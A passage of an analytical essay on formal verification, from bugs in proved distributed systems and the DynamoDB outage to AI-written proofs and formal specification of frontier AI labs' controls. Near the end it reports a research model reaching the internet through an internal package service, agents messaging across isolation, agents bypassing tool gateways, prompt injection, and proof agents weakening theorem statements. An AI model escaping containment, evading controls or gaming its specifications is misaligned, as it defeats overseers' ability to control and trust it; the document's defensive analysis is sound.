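|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The "shim layer" is the code that connects the proved part of a system to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 bugs in this layer made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs there.

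The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it didn't require the server to recognise duplicate requests. Clients resend a request if they get no reply, so a server may receive the same request twice. If the request is to add one to a counter, carrying it out twice gives the wrong total. IronFleet's server did recognise duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines, the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because an application can remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make the gap clear.

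Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose someone sets a document's status to "draft" and then to "final", and a colleague who sees "final" records an approval elsewhere. If the network then delivers the first message again, the server changes the status back to "draft". A third person now sees the approval but not the "final" status that led to it. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model requires. That is what the theorem guarantees, but UDP does not meet the requirement.

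In Verdi, the code that saves a server's state to disk was unproved. After every 1,000 events, it emptied the old saved copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

The most alarming tool bug was in the program that builds IronFleet. Whenever the prover crashed, this program accepted any code, even code that asserted something false. It read the error count in the verifier's output and stopped before the line reporting the crash. Such crashes happened in practice because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start.

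One of Verdi's crashes occurred in a function that the proof assistant Coq had generated from a proved definition. When a server rejoined after a long absence, the function listed the log entries the server had missed, calling itself once for each entry. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, these nested calls used up the available memory and crashed the leader. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory it needed. Fonseca and colleagues group this bug with those in the connecting code because it arose in the environment that runs the program.

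One explanation for the lack of protocol bugs is redundancy. A proved component can violate its property only if the code contains an error and the specification or the tool contains another that hides it.

They also sampled a year of bug reports from four deployed systems without proofs. All four had protocol bugs, so the proofs probably prevented errors that mature systems still have. But only 12 of the 555 reports were about protocols, compared with 230 about storage on a single machine and 160 about management tools. A protocol proof would have addressed about 2% of the reported bugs, though these may have been among the worst, since a protocol error can damage every copy of the data.

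### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ on DynamoDB's replication protocol for more than a decade when a fault made the database unreachable in the Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. The fault was in an unmodelled component, the automation that manages DynamoDB's network addresses. Programs connect to DynamoDB by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into the addresses of machines that share the traffic.

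AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two parts of this automation. A Planner regularly writes a new plan for distributing the traffic. Three Enactors in separate locations take the latest plan and apply it to one name after another. If one Enactor fails, the others continue. The outage began with this sequence:

1. Enactor A checks that its plan is newer than the one in force and starts to apply it. It repeatedly has to wait for other Enactors and falls far behind.
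2. The Planner writes many newer plans, and Enactor B applies one of these to every name.
3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main name and replaces the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check is out of date by now, and it doesn't check again.
4. Enactor B deletes all plans much older than its own, including the one that A has just put in force.
5. DynamoDB's main name now has no addresses, so new connections fail.

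Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, explained in a talk why the Enactors could not repair the damage (transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Each update also stores the current plan as a fallback for operators, and the code could not handle a missing plan, so engineers had to intervene by hand. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the extra Enactors, the clean-up and the fallback were all meant to make the system more reliable.

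Howard's team had formal models of many parts of DynamoDB but not of this one. After the outage, the team wrote a TLA+ model with the help of Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, and found that the original design was correct. Small later changes to the code had introduced the race. So a model written during design would not have exposed the race unless the team had kept comparing it with the code, as Microsoft's engineers do for CCF.

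The team then used Amazon Q to compare the model with the code that had been running during the outage. Some differences were deliberate simplifications, such as the model's fixed list of plans, whereas the real Planner never stops producing them. Other differences had led to the race. AWS had switched off the automation worldwide. The team fixed the code within two days and repeated the comparison, and by 28 October the automation was running again in every region. Howard said this analysis gave the team the confidence to switch it back on, so the model affected a release decision, though only after the outage.

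Even a model of the right component can miss this race if it combines too many actions into one step. Younas (2025) used Amazon's public account to model the race for the Spin model checker, and *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a translation of that model into TLA+. In the first translation, an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in a single step, so no other Enactor could intervene and cause the race. When these actions were three separate steps, the model violated the invariant that a deleted plan is never in force.

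Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, and the same caution applies to *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+*, which discusses a 28-day outage at Microsoft Azure. Models written after a failure show that a formal language can describe the fault, but not that engineers would have thought to model the component involved beforehand.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 a.m., but customers still could not start new virtual machines. AWS runs these on physical servers, and a program called DropletWorkflow Manager has to keep a lease on each server. Many leases had expired because renewing them depends on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the renewals timed out and the manager put them back in the queue.

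Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were in place again by 5:28, three hours after the original fault ended.

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, use the term "metastable failure" for a collapse that sustains itself after its trigger has disappeared. The usual classification, summarised in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), has four classes, based on whether the trigger and the sustaining effect each add work or reduce capacity. In the lease case, the trigger reduced capacity and the repeated renewals added work.

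One common failure is the retry storm. Isaacs and colleagues simulate a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives five. A client that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then falls back to five. The server stays overloaded for the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation if its queue can hold 150 requests, but recovers if the queue can hold only 35.

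The server needs 15 seconds to work through a queue of 150 requests, so clients time out long before it reaches theirs. It still processes those abandoned requests while clients retry, and each new request can lead to six attempts. Five new requests a second can therefore become 30, three times what the server can handle. A queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds, so most requests that enter it get an answer in time and the retries taper off.

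An ordinary safety check would miss this failure because the server never gives a wrong answer, and a full queue is not an error in itself. Engineers could add a maximum response time, which is a safety property. Newcombe and colleagues considered this unrealistic for AWS in 2015 because its disks and networks don't guarantee such a limit and very brief slowdowns are acceptable. A liveness check would also miss the failure, because it only requires the service to recover eventually, even if that takes a week.

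Exhaustive model checking also normally leaves out probability. It can show that a queue may fill up and may empty again, but not that filling takes minutes and emptying takes days. Alpern and Schneider's theorem that every property combines safety and liveness still holds, because it covers properties that a single run either has or lacks, while metastability depends on how probable the different runs are.

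Newcombe and colleagues warned about slowdowns caused by retries, but knew of no feasible way to predict them in a real system. Ten years later, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues proposed one in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025). They model a service as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state is a pair (u, v), where u is the number of requests at the server and v is the number of failed requests waiting to be retried.

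Roughly, the chain is metastable if it has two or more separate groups of states and takes much longer, on average, to move from one group to another than to reach one of the groups from any state. A healthy service stays in a group with short queues, and an overloaded one in a group with long queues. A simple queue without retries has no such groups, since it tends either to drain or to grow. In another example, after a brief spike, a service receiving 9.5 requests a second stays overloaded, but it recovers quickly if the operators limit the load to 8.

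These chains leave out a lot of detail, so AWS uses them mainly to decide what to examine more closely:

| Method | What it reproduces | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the chain | The most likely next move from each state | Milliseconds |
| Calculation on the chain | Average behaviour, such as recovery time | Seconds |
| Simulation | Each request, timeout and retry | Minutes |
| Emulation | The same on Amazon's real infrastructure, with a program that only waits | Hours |
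| Stress test | The service itself | Hours or more |

The methods don't always agree. In the example with the long queue, retries made up a 20% higher share of requests in the emulation than in the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues concede that the earlier results have little practical value to a service's operators until a stress test confirms them. The models still help narrow down which of the many possible settings to test. Brooker and Desai report that AWS also adds probabilities to existing TLA+ and P models to estimate response times.

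It is less clear what this work has changed. In May 2025 Isaacs and colleagues were already advising teams on settings to avoid, but they name no service that changed its settings as a result. The lease manager collapsed five months later. AWS responded by promising to test the manager's recovery and, in a related system, to limit incoming work based on queue length. It could have chosen both measures without a formal model. In July 2026, *Analysis for Better Resilience* (Isaacs, 2026) described further work on retry policies, which have to balance protecting the server with keeping the service available to clients.

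### Who reports on formal methods?

Most of the evidence on formal methods comes from organisations that adopted them and kept using them. Engineers who give up on a method have little reason to write about it. MongoDB's ten-week attempt to check logs is a rare published failure, and it appeared in the same paper as a success. Outages are easier to study because customers notice them and expect an explanation. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues) used public incident reports from many organisations to study how common metastable failures are. There seems to be no comparable record of abandoned specifications.

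Surveys do not show how often ordinary engineering teams try formal methods and stop. The *2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, asked 130 experts 30 questions. Their answers are useful as informed opinion, but a sample of specialists is a poor guide to what ordinary teams do. Ter Beek's later *Formal methods in industry* is more relevant because it covers industrial projects, but it gives no failure rate.

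People also rarely compare formal methods with equal spending on testing. In a thread on a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) stressed that Fonseca and colleagues' study had found no bugs in the proved protocols. Jones (2017) replied that the real question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study does not provide this comparison, because nobody built an unproved version of Verdi and tested it with the resources that went into the proofs.

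The unmanned aircraft experiment that Miller describes comes closest to such a comparison. Both teams worked from the same requirements and communicated only through one engineer at Lockheed Martin, and only the model-checking team found errors. However, the limited scope of the testing favored that team, as did Rockwell Collins's decision to first look for a part of the software that suited its model checker.

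Companies that sell testing have the opposite bias. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* stresses that a formal specification of Raft covers only the core of the protocol, and that the finished code depends on its programmers' assumptions. But the company concedes that without such a specification, programmers would produce "many orders of magnitude more bugs". The number is a guess, but the concession is notable because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

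### Testing what the proof assumes

Practitioners respond to these failures by arguing that writing down an assumption shows engineers where to test. Newcombe and colleagues start a design by specifying "what needs to go right", including what the system needs from its environment. For example, a design may depend on a process keeping its data in memory until it restarts, which engineers can then test separately.

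Fonseca and colleagues built a test suite called PK that skips the proved code and tests what surrounds it. For Verdi, PK checks that messages arrive intact between servers and between clients and servers, and that a server recovers its log correctly after a crash. It also gives the verifier deliberately wrong programs to see whether the verifier rejects them.

PK tests a specification by disabling random pieces of the program and running the verification again. If the program still passes, the specification may not require the disabled feature. PK rediscovered IronFleet's missing property this way, after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function it altered.

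PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. That probably overstates how well it would find unknown bugs, because Fonseca and colleagues designed it after finding these bugs. It misses the Verdi crash caused by an implicit assumption about memory. Tests also have to reach the relevant code, and ShardStore's tests did not while the test cache was too large.

DynamoDB's clean-up was safe only if no Enactor ever applied a very old plan. Howard said that the team had considered the return of an older plan, but never one that old. He also warned that a unit test could run a million times without producing the timing that caused the failure. AWS has a suitable technique, deterministic simulation, which runs a distributed system on a simulator that controls every delay. Such a test could have delayed one Enactor while the others continued, but someone would first have had to realise that the clean-up depended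 on no Enactor falling so far behind.

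## Which guarantees become worth having when AI writes the proofs?

The proofs about seL4 took 18 person-years, and few organisations could justify that for 10,000 lines of C. By late 2026, AI agents could write millions of lines of proof in a few weeks. This makes some guarantees much cheaper than others, because proving is only one of four costs:

- writing the specification
- proving that the program meets it
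- repairing the proof when the program changes
- reviewing what people still have to trust, such as the specification and the mathematical model of the processor

Jackson and Wing estimated that a proof costs ten times as much as its specification. If so, free proofs would cut the combined cost to one-eleventh, not counting repairs and review. People would still do most of the remaining work.

AI has reduced the work of proving more than any other part of verification. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Even tools that find most of a proof automatically needed hints that few developers had learned to write. In an early trial, described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Anthropic's coding agent completed many proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager".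 Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argued that proofs suit language models unusually well because a small, trustworthy program checks every step, so an invented argument is rejected without doing harm and the agent tries again.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem found a way to avoid most of the cost of specification as well. They started from fuzz tests, which programmers had already written for OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. A fuzz test passes arbitrary bytes to a piece of code. For a program that reads a lending library's catalogue, it could look like this:

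```
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_catalogue(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls the function with millions of generated inputs and reports any that make it crash. The corresponding theorem is about all inputs x up to a certain size:

size(x) < 64 MB ⇒ run(program, x) exits normally.

Here "run" means execution in a mathematical model of the processor and the program's Linux environment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. A more demanding fuzz test therefore gives a stronger theorem. If the programmer adds an assertion that saving the catalogue and reading it back changes nothing, the proof must also show that this assertion holds.

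Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs covering 239 fuzz tests across 123 libraries (packages of code that other programs use). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines. A compiled program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines of proof per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks the proofs, so nobody has to review them by hand, which would be impossible at this length.

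Anthropic's model, Claude, also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, some of which had gone unnoticed for years, and prepared fixes for them. OSS-Fuzz had been running the same tests, so this is good evidence that the proofs covered cases that random testing did not reach.

### What the theorem does not cover

The proofs cover only single-threaded test programs. They guarantee nothing about an application that calls the same library from several threads or calls its functions in a different order. The theorem also does not rule out wrong answers, and Anthropic observed in December that the logic bugs that cause them rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

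The compiled programs also differ from the ones most people use. Anthropic compiled the libraries for RISC-V processors and linked them with musl, a small version of the standard C library, but acknowledges that most users have x86 or ARM processors and a larger C library, glibc. The security company Zellic began work on x86 in mid-September 2026, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder it is. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, while the version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316, with 45 jumps.

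Six weeks later, Zellic published a proof covering every run of one small x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it. The proof assumes a particular processor model and a kernel that grants every memory request. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins. Leip presents this as a research preview, and it is still some way from covering 123 libraries.

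So far, the fixes matter more to most users than the theorems, because a corrected line of C helps on every processor, while the guarantee applies only to the RISC-V program.

### Signal's library, down to machine code

The messaging app Signal needs much stronger guarantees than freedom from crashes. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code had proved the core protections in Signal's cryptographic library, libsignal, down to machine instructions.

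DeepMind's researchers checked a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) lists the properties they checked. Messages stay confidential, and nobody can forge them. Someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages (forward secrecy), and the conversation can become private again after a theft (post-compromise security).

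The proofs use two kinds of model. Proofs in a computational model put an upper limit on the chance that a realistic attacker succeeds, assuming that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. DeepMind used this model for attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic model is simpler but less realistic, because it assumes that nobody can break encryption without the right key. DeepMind used it to show that the initial key exchange stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer.

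The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, according to DeepMind's paper. (The announcement gives "over three million", perhaps because it counts only part of the work.) People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the security specifications and the description of the ARM processor's instructions. An expert checking 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours to check those lines and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to check the proof.

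*DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) describes how language models translated Signal's security goals into mathematical specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification before other agents started on the proofs. This order matters because an expert who sees a specification after its proof has succeeded has a reason to accept it.

The project took four weeks. It found no new flaws, though the agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) notes that the proofs do not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or side channels such as timing. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but DeepMind did not check WhatsApp's software.

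### What the benchmarks measure

Writing a proof for a given specification has become routine, at least for small programs. Writing the right specification has not:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write code and a proof for each of 423 given Lean specifications | GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% |
| Translate graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean | 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful |
| Write a TLA+ specification of an existing system | Nearly 100% for syntax, about 46% for agreement with the code |

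The first result is from Yao's (2026) MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. The model could make up to 50 attempts or queries per task and search Lean's mathematical library. Yao concludes that the field needs harder tasks drawn from modern code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects the other two results. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells expert verification, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still necessary, but their examples are easy to check.

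In one case, researchers asked Claude to specify how the database etcd implements the Raft protocol. Its answer was essentially the specification from the published Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In another case, a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

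Newer models may well do better on all three tasks. But a benchmark with fixed specifications cannot show whether anyone needed those guarantees, how long a person would take to review them, or whether the proofs would still work after a year of changes to the code.

### Finding a specification that says too little

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, uses a sorting function to introduce property-based testing. The test checks that no item in the result is larger than the next, so a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass. A proof of the same property would be just as weak.

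Engineers can look for such gaps with a few extra checks:

- **Is the premise possible?** Give at least one input that satisfies it. This would have exposed the claim about 3ˣ.
- **Does the specification reject wrong answers?** For the input [2, 1], the sorting property accepts [], [1] and [1, 1] as well as [1, 2].
- **Is there only one acceptable answer?** If post(x, y) means that y is an acceptable result for x, prove that post(x, y) ∧ post(x, z) ⇒ y = z. The sorting property fails until the engineer also requires the result to contain exactly the same items as the input.
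- **Does a broken program fail?** Put an error into the code and try to prove the theorem again, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet.

The first three checks are small theorems, so AI has made them easier to prove too. The third does not suit every program. A scheduler, for example, may have several equally good choices.

DeepMind used a version of the last check. It put two historical bugs back into test versions of the Signal program, and the agents proved that each version violated a symbolic security theorem. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the theorem, since an agent can fail for many reasons. But two known bugs are a small sample, and they tested only the symbolic theorems.

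Sometimes the specification is correct but the model of the code is wrong. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents translate functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, line by line. Before proving anything, the agents ran each translation and the original function on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work. Even a good translation needs assumptions. The function that calculates the length of a range requires a nonzero step, and every proof about it assumes this, so the proofs do not cover a caller that passes zero.

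A second AI reviewer is useful but not enough. In a study of specifications for Verus, a verification tool for Rust, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Translating the code mechanically is safer. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses existing tools to convert production Rust code into Lean and leaves only the proofs to AI. If the translator makes a mistake, fixing one rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it.

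Reviewers also have to look for axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. When a company announced that it had verified part of SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, the Ethereum Foundation published a review that compared the announcement with the axioms in the proof code. Readers cannot learn which axioms a proof assumes from the phrase "formally verified", which people use for many different things, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

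No technical check can determine what a program is meant to do. Maaz and colleagues' agent reported that a Python function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was using the older Julian calendar.

### What happens when the code changes

A proof about a compiled program covers that exact program. A one-line fix or a new compiler version produces a different program, so the old proof may no longer apply. Older proofs of whole programs with the solver Z3 had a similar weakness. According to the Lean project (2026), they were too brittle because small edits to the code could break them.

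AI makes proofs easier to maintain because nobody has to understand the old proof. If a repair is too difficult, the agent can discard the proof and start again, so a repair should never take much more work than proving the theorem from scratch. The specification of a fuzz-test theorem usually stays the same when the code changes, so making proofs faster to write also limits the time needed to maintain them. A team that merges several changes a day would still need repairs to take minutes or hours rather than weeks.

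Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem statement. A team can guard against this by keeping specifications in separate files, letting agents rewrite proofs freely, and requiring a person to approve every change to a specification or an axiom. Reviewers would then check a few changed lines instead of hundreds of thousands.

Copies of the code are harder to maintain. Andrews and Zhang's copy covers part of Python 3.15.2 in 613,318 lines of Lean. After each new Python release, someone has to check which of the 4,071 accepted functions still match it.

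### Decisions so far

Most of the changed decisions are bug fixes. Anthropic's project found errors including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and the bug now has a public security advisory. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, had a model formalise the company's toolkit for building agents and got 16 proposed code changes that fix bugs, including race conditions. Andrews and Zhang's work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

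Many of these fixes may not have needed a proof. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the vulnerabilities its models find by any method. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 to open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 629. Maaz and colleagues got corrections into the numerical package NumPy and other projects with property-based tests alone. Finding bugs is no longer the bottleneck, since Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report them.

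The same count includes a serious flaw in AWS's Firecracker. A guest virtual machine could change the size of a data queue after the queue was in use and make Firecracker write outside its memory. AWS's Kani harnesses therefore either did not reach this code or did not include the property that the flaw violated.

Some people have changed how they build software. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, began proving properties of one of its designs when the design existed only as a document. Its *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a bug that the proof work exposed within weeks, before anyone had implemented the design. The company later proved that the C++ function matched its model. An engineer at zkSecurity has AI agents write programs directly in RISC-V assembly, together with Lean proofs, without using Rust or C. The idea comes from a 2013 paper, but the labour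 of writing proofs by hand had made it unattractive.

The Signal result is still closer to a demonstration. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said it increased his confidence in the code, but he did not name a decision it changed. A failed proof probably would have changed one, because Signal could have sent its users a corrected version. The Python interpreter that Claude wrote for Anthropic's project, using Verus for verification, is also a demonstration unless someone adopts it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends choosing small, widely used programs and making concrete plans for adoption when the verification work is funded.

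Formal guarantees would let engineers make decisions that they can't justify with bug reports. For example, if Chromium's engineers had a proof that a C library never corrupts memory on their users' processors, they could consider running it outside a sandbox, as they are allowed to do with safe Rust.

### Short specifications and long proofs

AI-written proofs help most when the specification is short or many programs can share it. Suppose people need T hours to review the model of the processor and s hours to review each program's own specification. For N programs, the review takes T/N + s hours per program. Anthropic's 239 theorems share one processor model, and s is the time needed to read a fuzz test. For Signal, s includes the time needed to review specifications that only cryptographers can judge.

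| Guarantee | What people must review | Where it is now worth considering |
|---|---|---|
| No crash or memory error | A fuzz test and a shared model of the machine | Widely used libraries that read untrusted data |
| Same results as a simple program or a published standard | The simple program, or a translation of the standard | Compression, file formats and hand-optimised code |
| Security of one protocol | Specifications written for that protocol | Protocols with very many users |
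| The product does what its users want | Requirements that nobody has fully written down | Only for the parts that people can state precisely |

Anthropic's project includes a guarantee of the second kind, a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Guarantees like this are probably the most useful addition, because they cover wrong answers as well as crashes and the specification already exists in some form. They also matter for speed, since an agent that could have verified SLOTHY's faster version of RSA would have removed AWS's reason for leaving that version out of its cryptographic library.

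## Which parts of a frontier AI developer's systems can be formally described?

Even an easy proof is useful only if someone can state what to prove. Companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, run storage, networks and approval processes much like those of other cloud businesses, and existing tools can check many claims about these systems. Programs outside a model can also apply exact rules to what it does. It is much harder to describe what happens inside the model, and harder still to define how the company wants it to behave.

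### Weights, training jobs and reviews

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Eleven of the company safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include security for weights. One possible rule is that only named people may read the weights, and only after two colleagues approve. For every request q,

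allowed(q) ∧ reads_weights(q) ⇒ person(q) ∈ named ∧ approvals(q) ≥ 2.

Amazon's Zelkova is already used to check who a storage policy gives access to. But someone with access to the model's weights can still leak them, and the weights are also in the memory of every machine that runs the model, where storage policies don't apply.

The connections between training jobs and the internet can be formally described. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls designed so that one compromised job or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. An engineer could draw every machine and service as a point and every permitted connection as an arrow, and mark as guards the points that forward only approved traffic. Every path from a training job to the internet must then pass through at least two guards. A program can check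 this by giving each guard a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero, then finding the path with the lowest total weight. If that total is two or more, breaking any single guard still leaves at least one other on every path.

The Little Bird helicopter is the best evidence that engineers can base security on such a diagram. However, the diagram has to be complete, and one flaw can break two guards that run the same software. In July 2026, a research model at OpenAI reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Agents that should have been separate also exchanged messages through it. A diagram that included the service and its connections would have shown both routes, but a check could have passed if the diagram omitted them.

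The order of reviews before a release is simple to specify. In April 2025 OpenAI described two reports, one on a model's dangerous capabilities and one on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. For every model m, the rule is

release(m) ⇒ both reports on m reviewed earlier ∧ leadership approved m earlier.

Release software can enforce this by refusing to publish a model until the approvals are recorded. In the rule, m has to identify the exact weights, or a review of the March version could authorise the June version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring safety documentation before a frontier training run continues, and a rule of the same form would cover that requirement. Such rules cannot establish that the reviewers did their work well.

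### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out how the company contains its models from training to release. One of the systems involved halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, as OpenAI's *Control Room* explains. For a job j, this is the property

□(halt(j) ⇒ □₍>35₎ ¬output(j))

where □₍>35₎ means "at every moment more than 35 seconds later". (A full version would allow for someone restarting the job.) Logicians call this a bounded-response property, because the response must come before a deadline. The deadline makes it a safety property, so a log that shows output 36 seconds after the order refutes it.

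OpenAI stops a job on the servers that run the model, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into their own programs. According to 日本時事新聞, there is a delay in stopping a job because the servers store the answer when they check whether it may run. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

Engineers could prove a limit on how long a job keeps running after a halt order, as a simplified design with invented numbers illustrates. Each server regularly asks a controller whether a job may continue. A "yes" is valid for 30 seconds from the moment the server sent the question, and a server without a valid "yes" stops within two seconds. After a halt order arrives, the controller answers "no" to every question, so any "yes" still valid must answer a question sent before the order arrived. That "yes" expires within 30 seconds of the order's arrival, so every server stops within 32 seconds.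 This limit holds for any number of servers and any network delay. If the controller crashes, the servers receive no new "yes" and the job also stops.

The argument would fail if the 30 seconds began when the answer arrived, because a "yes" that spent ten seconds in the network could then keep the job running until second 42. A model checker could find this sequence of events before anyone built the system.

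| Claim | How to establish it |
|---|---|
| The deadline holds for every order of messages and crashes | Model checking or a proof about the design |
| A server never continues on an expired permission | Proof about the server's code |
| No research job can get output any other way | Analysis of access rules, and an inventory of the machines |
| A server stops within two seconds of losing permission | Measurement under heavy load |
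| Clocks stay accurate, even after a machine has been suspended | Measurement and continuous monitoring |

Measurement gives weaker assurance than proof. If 10,000 halt drills all meet the deadline, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only under the conditions of the drills.

The property also covers only the time after the order. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. The 35 seconds is negligible compared with that delay. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If the September alert had that priority, staff missed the deadline. A program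 can check the logs for such delays, but a proof cannot guarantee that people will decide on time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

### Permission rules for agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a program that sends email. Its developer can instruct it to stay within certain limits, but it may misinterpret or fail to follow them. AWS's AgentCore service can place a gateway between the agent and its tools to check each call against rules written in the Cedar policy language. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature in March.

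Each rule specifies who acts, what they do and what they do it to, and may add conditions, as *AutoCedar* (2026) explains. A library could use this simplified rule to let an agent waive small fines:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"front-desk",
  action == Action::"waive_fine",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 20 };
```

AWS says the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits. If this is the only rule, the agent cannot waive a fine of $21 or delete a borrower's record, whatever a borrower tells it. The evidence for the rule engine is unusually good, since Cedar's developers proved properties of a model of it and test the production code against that model every day. But the guarantee covers only calls that go through the gateway, and an agent that can also run commands on a computer with its own internet connection may be able to bypass the gateway.

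The rules can also have gaps. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that one security gate looked for an email's destination in fields with singular names such as "recipient" and "email", while the email tool in AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks for agents, uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

A rule that checks each call separately cannot prevent a harmful sequence of permitted calls. The library's agent could cancel a $100 debt by waiving five $20 fines. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes rules that take earlier calls into account. These rules can require a certain order of steps, require human approval for high-value actions, or limit the total money involved in a session. The library could set a $50 limit per session, and the gateway would enforce this invariant by keeping a running total.

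### CaMeL and prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads the text follows them. Developers can train models to resist these attacks, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what the hidden instructions can affect.

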